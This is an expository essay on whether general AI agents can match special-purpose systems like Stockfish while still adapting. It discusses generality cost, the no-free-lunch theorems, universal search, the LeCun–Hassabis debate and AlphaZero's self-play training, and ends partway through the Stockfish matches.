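# Can a general AI agent match special-purpose systems and still adapt to new problems?

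## What it means for a general agent to match a specialist

Stockfish is a computer program that only plays chess. It takes a position, calculates what could follow from the available moves, and returns the move with the best score. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, such engines process millions of positions per second. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can play chess too, but the same neural network also writes computer programs and answers medical questions. It acquired most of these abilities by learning to predict text.

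A language model needs a written description of the board to play chess. ChessBenchLLM, a public ranking of language models by chess strength, sends each model the position, the moves so far and the opponent's last move, and the model must reply with a single move. A model that replies with an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. Chess engines don't need this rule because they choose only from legal moves.

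Stockfish is a special-purpose system, or specialist, because its developers designed it for one task, playing chess. To replace such specialists, a general system must perform as well as each specialist on that specialist's task. It must also remain able to adapt, meaning it can reach a given level of performance on a new task within a reasonable amount of time, data or attempts.

Matching a specialist and adapting to new problems are each much easier to achieve alone than together. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with hypothetical figures for ticket booking. A specialist agent might book flights with 95% accuracy but do badly with hotels and rental cars, while an agent that handles flights, hotels, restaurants and events might manage only 80% on flights and 75% across all four. The general agent does worse on flights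 because the training and network capacity used for hotels is no longer available for flights. Sharing these resources can also help, since a form on a hotel website works much like a form on an airline's. Only an experiment will show which effect is larger for a particular set of tasks.

How new the task is also matters. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four levels, in order of increasing difficulty. The first is a familiar request in unfamiliar words, and the second is an unfamiliar task in a familiar environment. The third is a familiar task in an environment with a different structure, such as booking a flight on Frontier's website after training only on Delta's. The fourth is a different domain, such as hotel reservations after training on online shopping. By this standard even Stockfish adapts a little, because it can handle chess positions that have never arisen before, though it can't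 play draughts at all.

### Three meanings of "general"

People apply the word "general" to three different things, and for chess the answer changes with each of them.

A general learning method is a single training procedure that users run separately for each task, producing a new specialist each time. DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example. It used the same procedure to train one network for chess, another for shogi and another for Go, each time by having the program play against itself. The chess network can match a dedicated chess engine such as Stockfish, but neither can play Go. Only the training procedure is general, so adapting to a new game requires another training run.

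A general model is a single trained network that performs many tasks with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In November 2026, general models did not match specialist systems at chess. The best language model in ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* was rated below the top engine in the same table, and Stockfish is far stronger than that engine. But a general model is easy to try on a new problem. A user can type in the rules of a newly invented game and the model will attempt it immediately, without further training, though it may not play well.

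A general agent with tools is a general model that can also run code, call specialists or build them. Such an agent could install Stockfish and play the moves it returns, which would match Stockfish's strength apart from any copying errors. That is enough for someone who only wants good chess moves, but it doesn't show whether a general network can acquire a specialist's skill, because Stockfish supplied all of the chess. An agent that writes its own chess engine is an intermediate case, since a special-purpose program chooses the moves but a general system produced that program. An agent with tools adapts easily to a new problem when a suitable tool exists, but otherwise it must build one or rely on the model alone.

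Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their own field, between generalizable frameworks and generalizable agents. A framework is generalizable if training on household data gives good results on household tasks, and training on web data gives equally good results on web tasks. An agent is generalizable if it performs consistently across different scenarios, especially those missing from its training data. A generalizable framework does not guarantee a generalizable agent, since an agent built with one and trained on household chores may still fail at web tasks. In the same way, AlphaZero's success with three games is evidence about the training procedure, but it does not show what any single network can do.

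The comparison also depends on the harness, the software around a model that determines the input it receives, the tools it has and how its answers are checked. ChessBenchLLM's harness, for example, allows a single retry after an illegal move. The same model would lose fewer games by forfeit if it had a list of legal moves or unlimited retries, and hardly any if it could use Stockfish. So a claim that a general system has or has not matched a specialist is incomplete unless it specifies both the model and the harness.

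### Putting a number on the gap

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure for what a system gives up by being general. They call it generalizability cost; the shorter "generality cost" will do here. For n tasks, it is the average amount by which the specialists outscore the one general system:

generality cost = (1/n) × Σ (specialist's accuracy on task i − generalist's accuracy on task i)

Suppose the specialist for one task scores 90 and the specialist for another scores 80, while one general system scores 88 and 81 on the same tasks. Subtracting the generalist's scores from the specialists' gives differences of 2 and −1, which average 0.5 points. An average of zero would mean that the generalist equals the specialists on average, and a negative average would mean that it beats them.

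An average can hide large differences between tasks. A generalist with scores of 70 and 99 against the same two specialists would also have a cost of 0.5, although it is 20 points worse at the first task and 19 points better at the second. Zhang and colleagues raise the same worry about overall scores, citing a web agent that scored 43.1% overall but succeeded on 61.3% of social forum tasks and 14.6% of content management tasks. They suggest reporting the standard deviation across task categories next to the average. The cost should likewise be reported with the standard deviation of the individual differences in its formula.

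The choice of specialist matters even more. The survey suggests comparing an agent trained on data for all n tasks with one trained only on data for the task in question. This isolates the effect of breadth, because everything else can stay the same, but it doesn't show how the generalist compares with the best existing specialist. A language model with extra training on chess games alone would be a fair specialist for the survey's comparison, yet it could be far weaker than Stockfish. The same generalist might therefore nearly match the specialist in a controlled experiment and fall far short of the best specialist in open competition.

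The formula also doesn't measure adaptation. It averages over a fixed list of tasks, so a system could achieve a cost of zero on all of them and still be unable to learn another. Adaptation needs to be measured separately, on tasks outside the list.

Chess has no accuracy score of the kind the formula requires. Players have ratings instead, usually on the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

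expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. The player's expected score per game is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.36 when it is 100 points, 0.24 at 200 points, 0.09 at 400 points (one point in eleven games), and about 0.01 at 800 points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the player by ten. After a game, the player's rating rises or falls according to how far the actual score differed from the expected one.

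A general agent matches a chess engine if it scores about half the points against it over a long series of games. In mid-November 2026, the top-ranked language model on ChessBenchLLM had a rating of 2243, and the highest-rated engine had 2357. That 114-point gap gives the model an expected score of roughly 0.34 per game against the engine, but the estimate is uncertain because the model had played only 13 rated games. The site uses Glicko-2, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

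Elo ratings have no ceiling, whereas accuracy stops at 100%. On an easy test, a specialist and a generalist may both score 99%, which hides any gap between them. In chess, a stronger engine can always earn a higher rating. Elo ratings are also relative to a pool of players. ChessBenchLLM ties its ratings to those of the chess website Lichess, and estimates that a rating of 2243 there corresponds to about 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool, and rating points can't sensibly be averaged with percentages when computing a generality cost.

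### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether generality is a coherent aim, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." He argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialized. He said people think they are general because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

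LeCun had held this view for some time. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* describes a talk in which he said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I hate that term," and pointed out that people can consider only the problems they can imagine. On the podcast, he used chess as his example. He said humans are bad at it because good play requires exploring a huge tree of possible continuations, and the human brain lacks the memory for that. Computers also mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can.

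Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Hassabis did not claim that people or machines have this ability. Citing the no-free-lunch theorem, he accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. According to The Decoder, he regards human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. On this view, their architecture could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

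Hassabis also said that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, may not play perfectly, since he has limited memory and limited time for each move. But he was impressed that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

LeCun and Hassabis measured generality differently. LeCun asked what share of all possible tasks a real, finite mind can do well, while Hassabis asked what a type of system could learn without resource limits. That share may be tiny even if the type of system could learn a vast range of tasks. Neither answer is enough to tell how well a language model should do against Stockfish on a fixed budget.

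Hassabis's target is also lower, in one respect, than matching specialists. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis, speaking at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can." A system that played chess as well as Carlsen would meet that standard for chess but would still lose badly to Stockfish. The standard is demanding on adaptation, and Hassabis thought current systems fell short of it. Kahn reports that he listed learning from a few examples, learning continuously and better long-term memory among the missing pieces.

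### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, February 2026) develops LeCun's side of the argument more fully. It proposes replacing AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do.

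Goldfeder and colleagues measure SAI by how quickly an agent adapts, meaning how fast it acquires new skills and learns new tasks. They sort existing definitions of AGI partly by whether a system must do tasks straight away or learn them, and they object to the first kind on practical grounds. The list of possible tasks is endless, so no set of tests could show that a system performs them all, but researchers can measure how fast it learns.

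They do not specify a unit for learning speed, and the choice could change the ranking. A program that learns a game in an afternoon by playing millions of games against itself is fast if speed is measured in hours but slow if it is measured in games played. They also acknowledge that they have not settled how to decide which tasks are useful enough to count.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the same AI should not fold both laundry and proteins, where folding a protein means predicting the molecule's three-dimensional shape. They consider it highly unlikely that a system with both jobs would surpass a specialist at either one. Their main reason is that resources are finite, and a system that concentrates them on one task can usually gain more there than a system that spreads them. They add that training on several tasks can cause negative transfer, in which training on some tasks worsens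 performance on another. This can happen when the tasks compete for space in the network or pull its weights in opposite directions. Their leading example of successful concentration is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that greatly improved the prediction of protein structures.

One objection to specialization is that, in the history of AI, methods that exploit more computing power have tended to beat methods that rely on human expertise. Richard Sutton called this the bitter lesson. Goldfeder and colleagues accept it but argue that it concerns how much a system's builders need to know, not how many tasks the system should work on. They expect that as computing power grows, the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from working on proteins alone.

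They also reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, a person has finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write. They use Carlsen as an example too, since he is good at chess by human standards but not by those of computers.

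Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception to the claim about proteins and laundry. A single system might match the protein specialist if it specializes internally, for instance by routing each query to a dedicated part of the network. Some large language models already route queries to different subsets of their weights. Such a model looks like one general model from the outside, but its success at both jobs would not refute the paper. Evidence could refute only the narrower claim that a system that shares its resources across unrelated tasks, without internal division of labour, will fall short of the specialists. The paper supports this claim by citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which Hassabis had already accepted as a limit on every finite system.

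## What mathematics says about the price of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, as does Hassabis, but it supports a weaker conclusion than its name suggests. David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997 for search problems, in which a program looks for a good input to an unknown function by trying inputs one at a time. They proved that if every possible function is equally likely, all search methods that never repeat an input perform equally well on average. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning, where a program is given a function's values at some inputs and must predict its values at others. Under the same assumption, every learning method has the same average accuracy on inputs it has not seen.

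### The smallest case

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. We can write each one as its three values in order, so 011 is the function that assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the other two. A prediction rule uses the first two values to predict the third. The table compares two rules.

| First two values | Functions that fit | "Repeat the second value" is right for | "Always guess 1" is right for |
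|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 111 |

Every rule for guessing the third value from the first two is right for four of the eight functions. Whatever the first two values are, exactly two functions fit them, and those two differ in the third value, so any guess is right for only one of them.

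The same holds for larger problems. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) shows that, averaged over all probability distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on data it has not seen. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that every learner fails at some task, because a learner whose error averages one half over all functions must have an error of at least one half on one of them.

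### Why real tasks break the assumption

The result changes when some functions are more likely than others. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 0.4 and the other six functions share the remaining 0.2 equally. "Repeat the second value" is now right 87% of the time, "always guess 1" is right 50% of the time, and "guess the opposite of the second value" is right only 13% of the time.

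Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses this dependence as an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Each list has one entry per possible function. In the three-input case, the first list can hold each function's probability, and the second can hold a 1 for each function where the rule is right and a 0 for the others. The inner product is then the rule's expected accuracy, which is high if the 1s fall on likely functions. If all eight functions are equally likely, every rule has an expected accuracy of 4 × 1/8, or one half, because it is right for four of them.

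For search, the theorem holds under a weaker condition called block uniformity. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) places two functions in the same block if each value occurs the same number of times in both. With three inputs, the functions with outputs 001, 010 and 100 form one block because each contains a single 1. A distribution is block uniform if all functions within a block are equally likely, even if some blocks are more likely than others. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), several researchers independently proved that all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if this condition holds.

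A search for the single 1 in that block shows why. If the block's three functions are equally likely, the search takes two tries on average, whatever the order of inputs. But if the 1 is at the first input 80% of the time and at each of the others 10%, starting with the first input takes 1.3 tries on average, while leaving it until last takes 2.7.

Block uniformity is not enough to make all prediction rules perform equally well. The distribution that favoured 000 and 111 was block uniform, since each of those functions is its own block, but one prediction rule still did much better than the others. The theorem for learning needs the stronger assumption that all functions are equally likely.

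Real tasks are unlikely to satisfy either condition. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that for a set of equally likely functions, the search theorem holds only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any member's values among the inputs always gives a function that is also in the set. Such sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets. With two possible values and three inputs, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets qualify, and with ten inputs only 2,047 of about 10^308 do. This count proves little by itself, because people don't choose their problems by picking a set of functions at random. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* points out that Igel and Toussaint later discarded the argument.

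The structure of real problems is a better reason. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint also argue that the problem classes people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. In chess, for example, two positions that differ by one pawn usually have related values, and an extra queen usually helps. If the correct values of all chess positions were shuffled among the positions, an extra queen would no longer indicate who is winning. In a block-uniform world, every such shuffled game would occur as often as chess itself, and across all of them Stockfish would evaluate positions no better than any other program.

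Almost all functions are patternless in this way. A function with 100 possible inputs and values of 0 or 1 takes 100 bits to list in full, and fewer than one in a million of these functions has a description shorter than 80 bits. An average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over problems with nothing to learn. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives simpler functions more weight and proves that some algorithms then do better than others. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, argues that because animals and computers do learn, the theorem's assumption can't be true of the world they learn in.

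*Statistical Learning Theory* illustrates the theorem with a general-purpose classifier that performs moderately on every kind of distribution. Its total performance equals that of classifiers that are strong on some distributions and weak on others. These totals include all the patternless problems, so a general system could do well on every structured task that people care about and offset this by doing poorly on problems nobody wants to solve. The theorem shows that both specialist and general systems need assumptions that fit their tasks, but it doesn't determine how large the gap between them is on any list of real tasks.

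### Dividing finite effort among many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues say their argument from finite resources is another way of stating the theorem. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each approaches zero. They conclude that a definition of general intelligence covering everything computable describes something nobody can build.

The resource argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits what a method can infer from the values observed so far and would hold even with unlimited energy. The resource argument also assumes that each task requires its own share of the effort. This is not always true. For example, the method of addition that children learn at school solves infinitely many problems.

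The argument is weaker still for a finite set of tasks that share structure. Suppose playing any one of ten board games well takes 100 units of training, of which 80 go to skills common to all ten, such as looking ahead, and 20 to skills specific to that game. Training ten specialists takes 1,000 units in total. One general model needs to learn the common skills only once, so it can match all ten specialists with 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 units. But if it had only the 100 units that one specialist gets, it would have 20 left after learning the common skills, or two per game, and would play every game worse than that game's specialist. If the games had nothing in common, the general model would need 1,000 units to match the specialists.

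The outcome therefore depends on how much the tasks share, and on whether the general model gets one specialist's budget or the combined budget of all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Their protein and laundry example is persuasive mainly because the two tasks seem to have so little in common.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use a result from complexity theory that planning problems can become intractable even in STRIPS, a simple formal language that describes each action by what it requires and what it changes. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the environments and goals it handles. Goldfeder and colleagues add that this result does not make planning impossible in practice. A general planner may also be fast on ordinary problems, so a worst-case bound is weak evidence of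 how it will perform on the tasks people give it.

### Universal search

A system can divide its time unevenly among an endless list of tasks and still give some to each, with half going to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. Leonid Levin used this kind of division in 1973 to construct an algorithm called universal search.

Universal search runs all possible programs side by side. A program that is L bits long gets 2^−L of the total time, so each extra bit halves its share. These shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The search checks each answer that a program produces and stops when one passes. If a specialist program of L bits solves a problem in S steps, including the check, universal search will solve it within about 2^L × S steps. This is true of every specialist program, including those nobody has written yet.

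The factor 2^L does not depend on the problem. Whether the specialist takes a second or a year to solve a problem, universal search is slower by at most this factor. Computer scientists say that universal search matches the specialist up to a constant, and they usually ignore constants when they study how running time grows with problem size.

In practice, the constant can be enormous. For a specialist program of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word stored as ordinary text, it is 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. If the specialist takes a microsecond, universal search may take 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. Real chess engines are millions of bits long, so the constant for them would be far larger.

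The search is much faster if the specialist has a shorter description. In a programming language with suitable built-in instructions, the same program might take 20 bits instead of 100, and the slowdown factor would be about a million. Prior knowledge can have the same effect, since it makes some programs much shorter to describe. Searching for a specialist can therefore be practical for a general system that already has most of the knowledge the specialist requires.

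Universal search also needs a quick way to check an answer. A program can quickly check a proposed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, but it has no comparably quick way to confirm that a move is the best in an ordinary chess position.

In 2002, Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that does not need such a check and replaces the huge multiplying factor with 5. It starts from an exact specification of the function to be computed, such as a slow but correct program. It then searches through mathematical proofs for other programs that provably compute the same function within a provable time limit, and it runs the one with the best limit found so far. For any such program with a time limit of t(x) on input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

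5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

The numbers d and c are the same for every input, but they are enormous. d grows exponentially with the length of the specialist program and its time limit, and c with the length of the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, c is more than 2^1000, or about 10^301 steps. For a large enough input, the first term would outweigh c, but nobody will ever run a computation that long.

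Hutter's guarantee applies only to programs that provably compute the specified function, so it doesn't cover Stockfish. Perfect chess is easy to specify, since a program could in principle search every continuation to the end of the game. But Stockfish estimates the values of positions, and nobody has proved that its moves are always perfect. The guarantee also excludes any other specialist that performs very well but hasn't been proved to compute its specified function.

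### Storing solutions or searching for them

Hernández-Orallo uses the quantities in universal search to compare a system that stores the solution to every task with one that finds solutions when it needs them. A task's difficulty is the length in bits of its shortest solution. There are up to 2^h different solutions of length h, so storing all of them up to length d takes (d − 1) × 2^(d+1) + 2 bits if they have nothing in common. That is about 5 megabytes for d = 20 and about 14 million gigabytes for d = 50.

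A system that searches needs very little storage but much more time. To estimate that time, Hernández-Orallo defines a task's difficulty as the length of its solution plus the logarithm of the number of steps the solution takes. Universal search then takes roughly 2^h steps on a task of difficulty h, or about a million steps at difficulty 20 and a million billion at difficulty 50.

The resources that both systems need grow exponentially. The first system must prepare for every possible task in advance, including tasks that never come up. The second works only on the tasks it meets, but it must solve them again each time unless it keeps the solutions it finds. Hernández-Orallo expects the best balance between ready-made and learned solutions to depend on the limits on a system's size and speed.

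### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence also gives less weight to longer programs. It scores an agent, written π, by adding up its results in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

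Under the formula, an agent scores well mainly by succeeding in many simple environments. If a chess environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play there adds at most 2^−1000 to an agent's score, so Stockfish's skill at chess would add almost nothing to its score. Adapting quickly also raises the score, because the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and any reward it misses while finding out counts against it.

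A finite system could get close to the highest possible score under this definition, although it might have to be impractically large. The formula's weights have a finite sum, so a long enough finite list of environments accounts for nearly all of the possible score. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment, but the formula doesn't require equal strength everywhere.

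The weights cause other problems. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Hernández-Orallo points out that a few environments hold most of the weight, so a high score doesn't guarantee success at a diverse set of tasks. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages can change an environment's complexity by a fixed number of bits, and because K is an exponent, this multiplies the weight. If chess becomes 50 bits shorter to describe, its weight grows by a factor of about 10^15. Two researchers using different but equally reasonable languages could therefore rank the same agents differently.

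### A general model with no excess loss

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) compares general and specialized language models on a fixed list of tasks. Dalla Riva proves that, under certain conditions, one general model matches every specialist on that specialist's own task.

Language models predict the next piece of text, and their loss measures how poor the predictions are. Some loss is unavoidable because the text itself is uncertain. The rest is called excess loss, and it arises when a model treats two situations as the same although different text follows in each. Suppose half of a model's documents are American and always continue with "color", while the other half are British and always continue with "colour". A model that distinguishes the two kinds of document can predict the word with certainty, but one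 that doesn't can only give each spelling a probability of one half, which adds 1 bit of excess loss per prediction.

The theorem concerns a general model trained on an equal mixture of several tasks. If its excess loss on the mixture is zero, its excess loss on each task is also zero, because the mixture's excess is the average of the tasks' excesses and none of those can be negative. A specialist can't have an excess loss below zero on its own task, so the general model matches the best possible specialist. Dalla Riva also proves that a specialist does strictly worse on any other task that depends on a distinction the specialist ignores.

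The important condition is zero excess loss. To meet it, the model must have enough capacity to distinguish any two situations that at least one task distinguishes. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions, so a network that is large enough for one task may be too small for ten. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will find such a model, even when one exists.

The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has. Dalla Riva treats any shortfall as a separate loss, the decoding gap, and leaves open how large it is for real models. In chess, this gap could account for nearly all of the difference between a language model and Stockfish. A written position distinguishes every arrangement of the pieces, so a model can represent the board perfectly and still be unable to calculate the best move.

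Finally, the model's weights must stay the same for all tasks. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each task violates this condition, but a model that routes queries to different parts of its network satisfies it if the weights and the routing rule are fixed. The theorem therefore covers the kind of internally specialized model that Goldfeder and colleagues allow as an exception to their claim.

The same framework shows how breadth could worsen predictions on some tasks when capacity is limited. Dalla Riva adds a penalty for complexity, so a model keeps a distinction only if it improves the model's predictions by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 bits and a distinction improves predictions by 0.5 bits on one task but is useless on nine others. A specialist in that task will keep it. A general model trained equally on all ten tasks will drop it, because the average improvement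 is only 0.05 bits. Distinctions that help with all ten tasks keep their full value. On this account, a general model with limited capacity would first lose the fine details that matter to only one specialist.

Zero excess loss on the training tasks doesn't guarantee success on a new one. If the new task depends on a distinction that none of the training tasks required, the simplest model with zero excess loss will have discarded it, and no prompt can restore it while the weights stay fixed. Dalla Riva observed a drop in performance of this kind in small language models trained on English, French and German. Their prediction error was higher on Italian and Finnish than on the training languages, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, which nobody has deciphered.

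### Measuring generality separately from capability

In the finite-resources argument, generality means success at everything. Hernández-Orallo agrees that no system with limited resources can achieve that, but he proposes calling a system general if it can solve all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty. By this definition, a child who can do every easy task and no hard ones would be highly general but not very capable.

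His measure starts from a curve that gives the share of tasks an agent solves at each level of difficulty h. Capability is the area under this curve. Effort is the same area with each task weighted by its difficulty, so harder tasks count for more. Generality follows from these two numbers:

spread = √(2 × effort − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

If an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The table applies the formulas to three invented agents, each with a capability of 10.

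| Agent | Tasks it solves | Effort | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All tasks up to difficulty 10 | 50 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half of the tasks at each difficulty up to 20 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 1% of the tasks at each difficulty up to 1,000 | 5,000 | 99.5 | 0.01 |

Agent C resembles a chess engine that solves only extremely hard problems of one kind. Agent C has the same capability as agent A but needs 100 times the effort. If tasks of every difficulty are equally likely, a system with limited resources does best by learning all the easy tasks first, which makes it general. Limited resources can therefore favour generality, the opposite of what Goldfeder and colleagues infer.

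Hernández-Orallo gives an example of an agent that can already solve every task up to difficulty 10. Extending its ability on all tasks to difficulty 11 takes 10.5 units of effort and adds 1 to its capability. The same effort could instead extend its ability on one tenth of the tasks to difficulty 17.6, but this would add only 0.76 to its capability.

A general agent loses this advantage if some hard tasks are much more common or valuable than others. Hernández-Orallo accepts that specialization is the better strategy in such an environment. Someone who only needs chess moves has no use for an agent that can do a little of everything, so much of the disagreement over specialization is about which tasks a system will face and how much each is worth.

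The measure also depends on the chosen set of tasks. Hernández-Orallo applied it to the World Computer Chess Championships of 2005 and 2015, treating each opponent as a task and its final score as the task's difficulty. An engine was general in this sense if it beat weaker opponents consistently and lost only to stronger ones. Zappa won the 2005 championship with the highest capability, 10.12, but its generality was only 0.28, partly because it drew with the program that finished last. Junior had a lower capability, 7.00, but a generality of 1.10. Average generality was 0.52 in 2005 and 0.87 in 2015, though the championships had different entrants and are not strictly comparable. All of these engines were specialists by ordinary standards, so generality here measures only how evenly they performed within chess.

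Whether more capable systems become less general is a separate empirical question. Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests were less closely correlated in a group of normal ability (0.47 on average) than in a group of low ability (0.78). If AI systems followed the same pattern, generality would become harder to maintain as they improved. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) did not find this pattern among programs entered in a 2015 video game competition or among simple agents in artificial worlds. But he considered two settings too few to establish the reverse, that more capable systems are more general.

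## Learning methods that master many games one at a time

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its skill came from chess knowledge that people had written into it. To evaluate a position, Deep Blue added up points for more than 8,000 features, and its designers tried to include every factor that chess books mention. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin advised the team. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reports that the engineers changed the weights of some features between games of the match.

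Deep Blue combined this evaluation with a search through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Its 480 custom chips examined an average of 200 million positions per second. A technique called alpha-beta pruning let it skip much of this search. If the program has already found a move that keeps the game level, and it finds a reply to another move that wins a piece for the opponent, it can reject that other move without examining the remaining replies.

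Stockfish had the same basic design in 2016, when it won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess programs. It also used many shortcuts that make sense only in chess or similar games. For example, it assumed that passing would be worse than making a move, except in the rare positions where having to move is a disadvantage. None of this work helped with Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody could write good evaluation rules for Go, so programs had to learn them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended that method to chess and shogi.

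### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). Its weights start out random, so its first outputs are useless. Training then repeats three steps.

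1. **Search.** From the current position, the program runs a series of simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation follows moves that have a high probability, a high average value or few visits so far, until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there. Good moves collect more visits, so the share of visits each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities.
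2. **Self-play.** The program uses these searches to choose the moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. **Training.** The program adjusts the network's weights so that its values move closer to the actual results and its probabilities move closer to the search's visit shares.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's value, π is each move's share of the search visits and p is the network's probability for each move. The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives two moves 50% each and a value of 0.2, but the search gives the first move 80% of the visits and the player wins, so z = 1. The value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The middle term is 0.69, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities were 80% and 20%. After many such corrections, the network can produce without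 a search what previously required one, which makes the next search stronger. Training a network to reproduce the output of a search in this way is a form of distillation.

Silver and colleagues supplied no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. They used the same network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to each game's typical number of legal moves.

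In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to generate games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that is equivalent to more than two years on one chip. The full training runs took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

### The matches against Stockfish

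In their first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. That 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at choosing which moves to examine.

The Chess Programming Wiki notes that critics objected to the playing conditions and that AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage. Each program had one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had analysed. At 70 million positions per second, it examined about four billion in a minute, far more than a gigabyte can hold.

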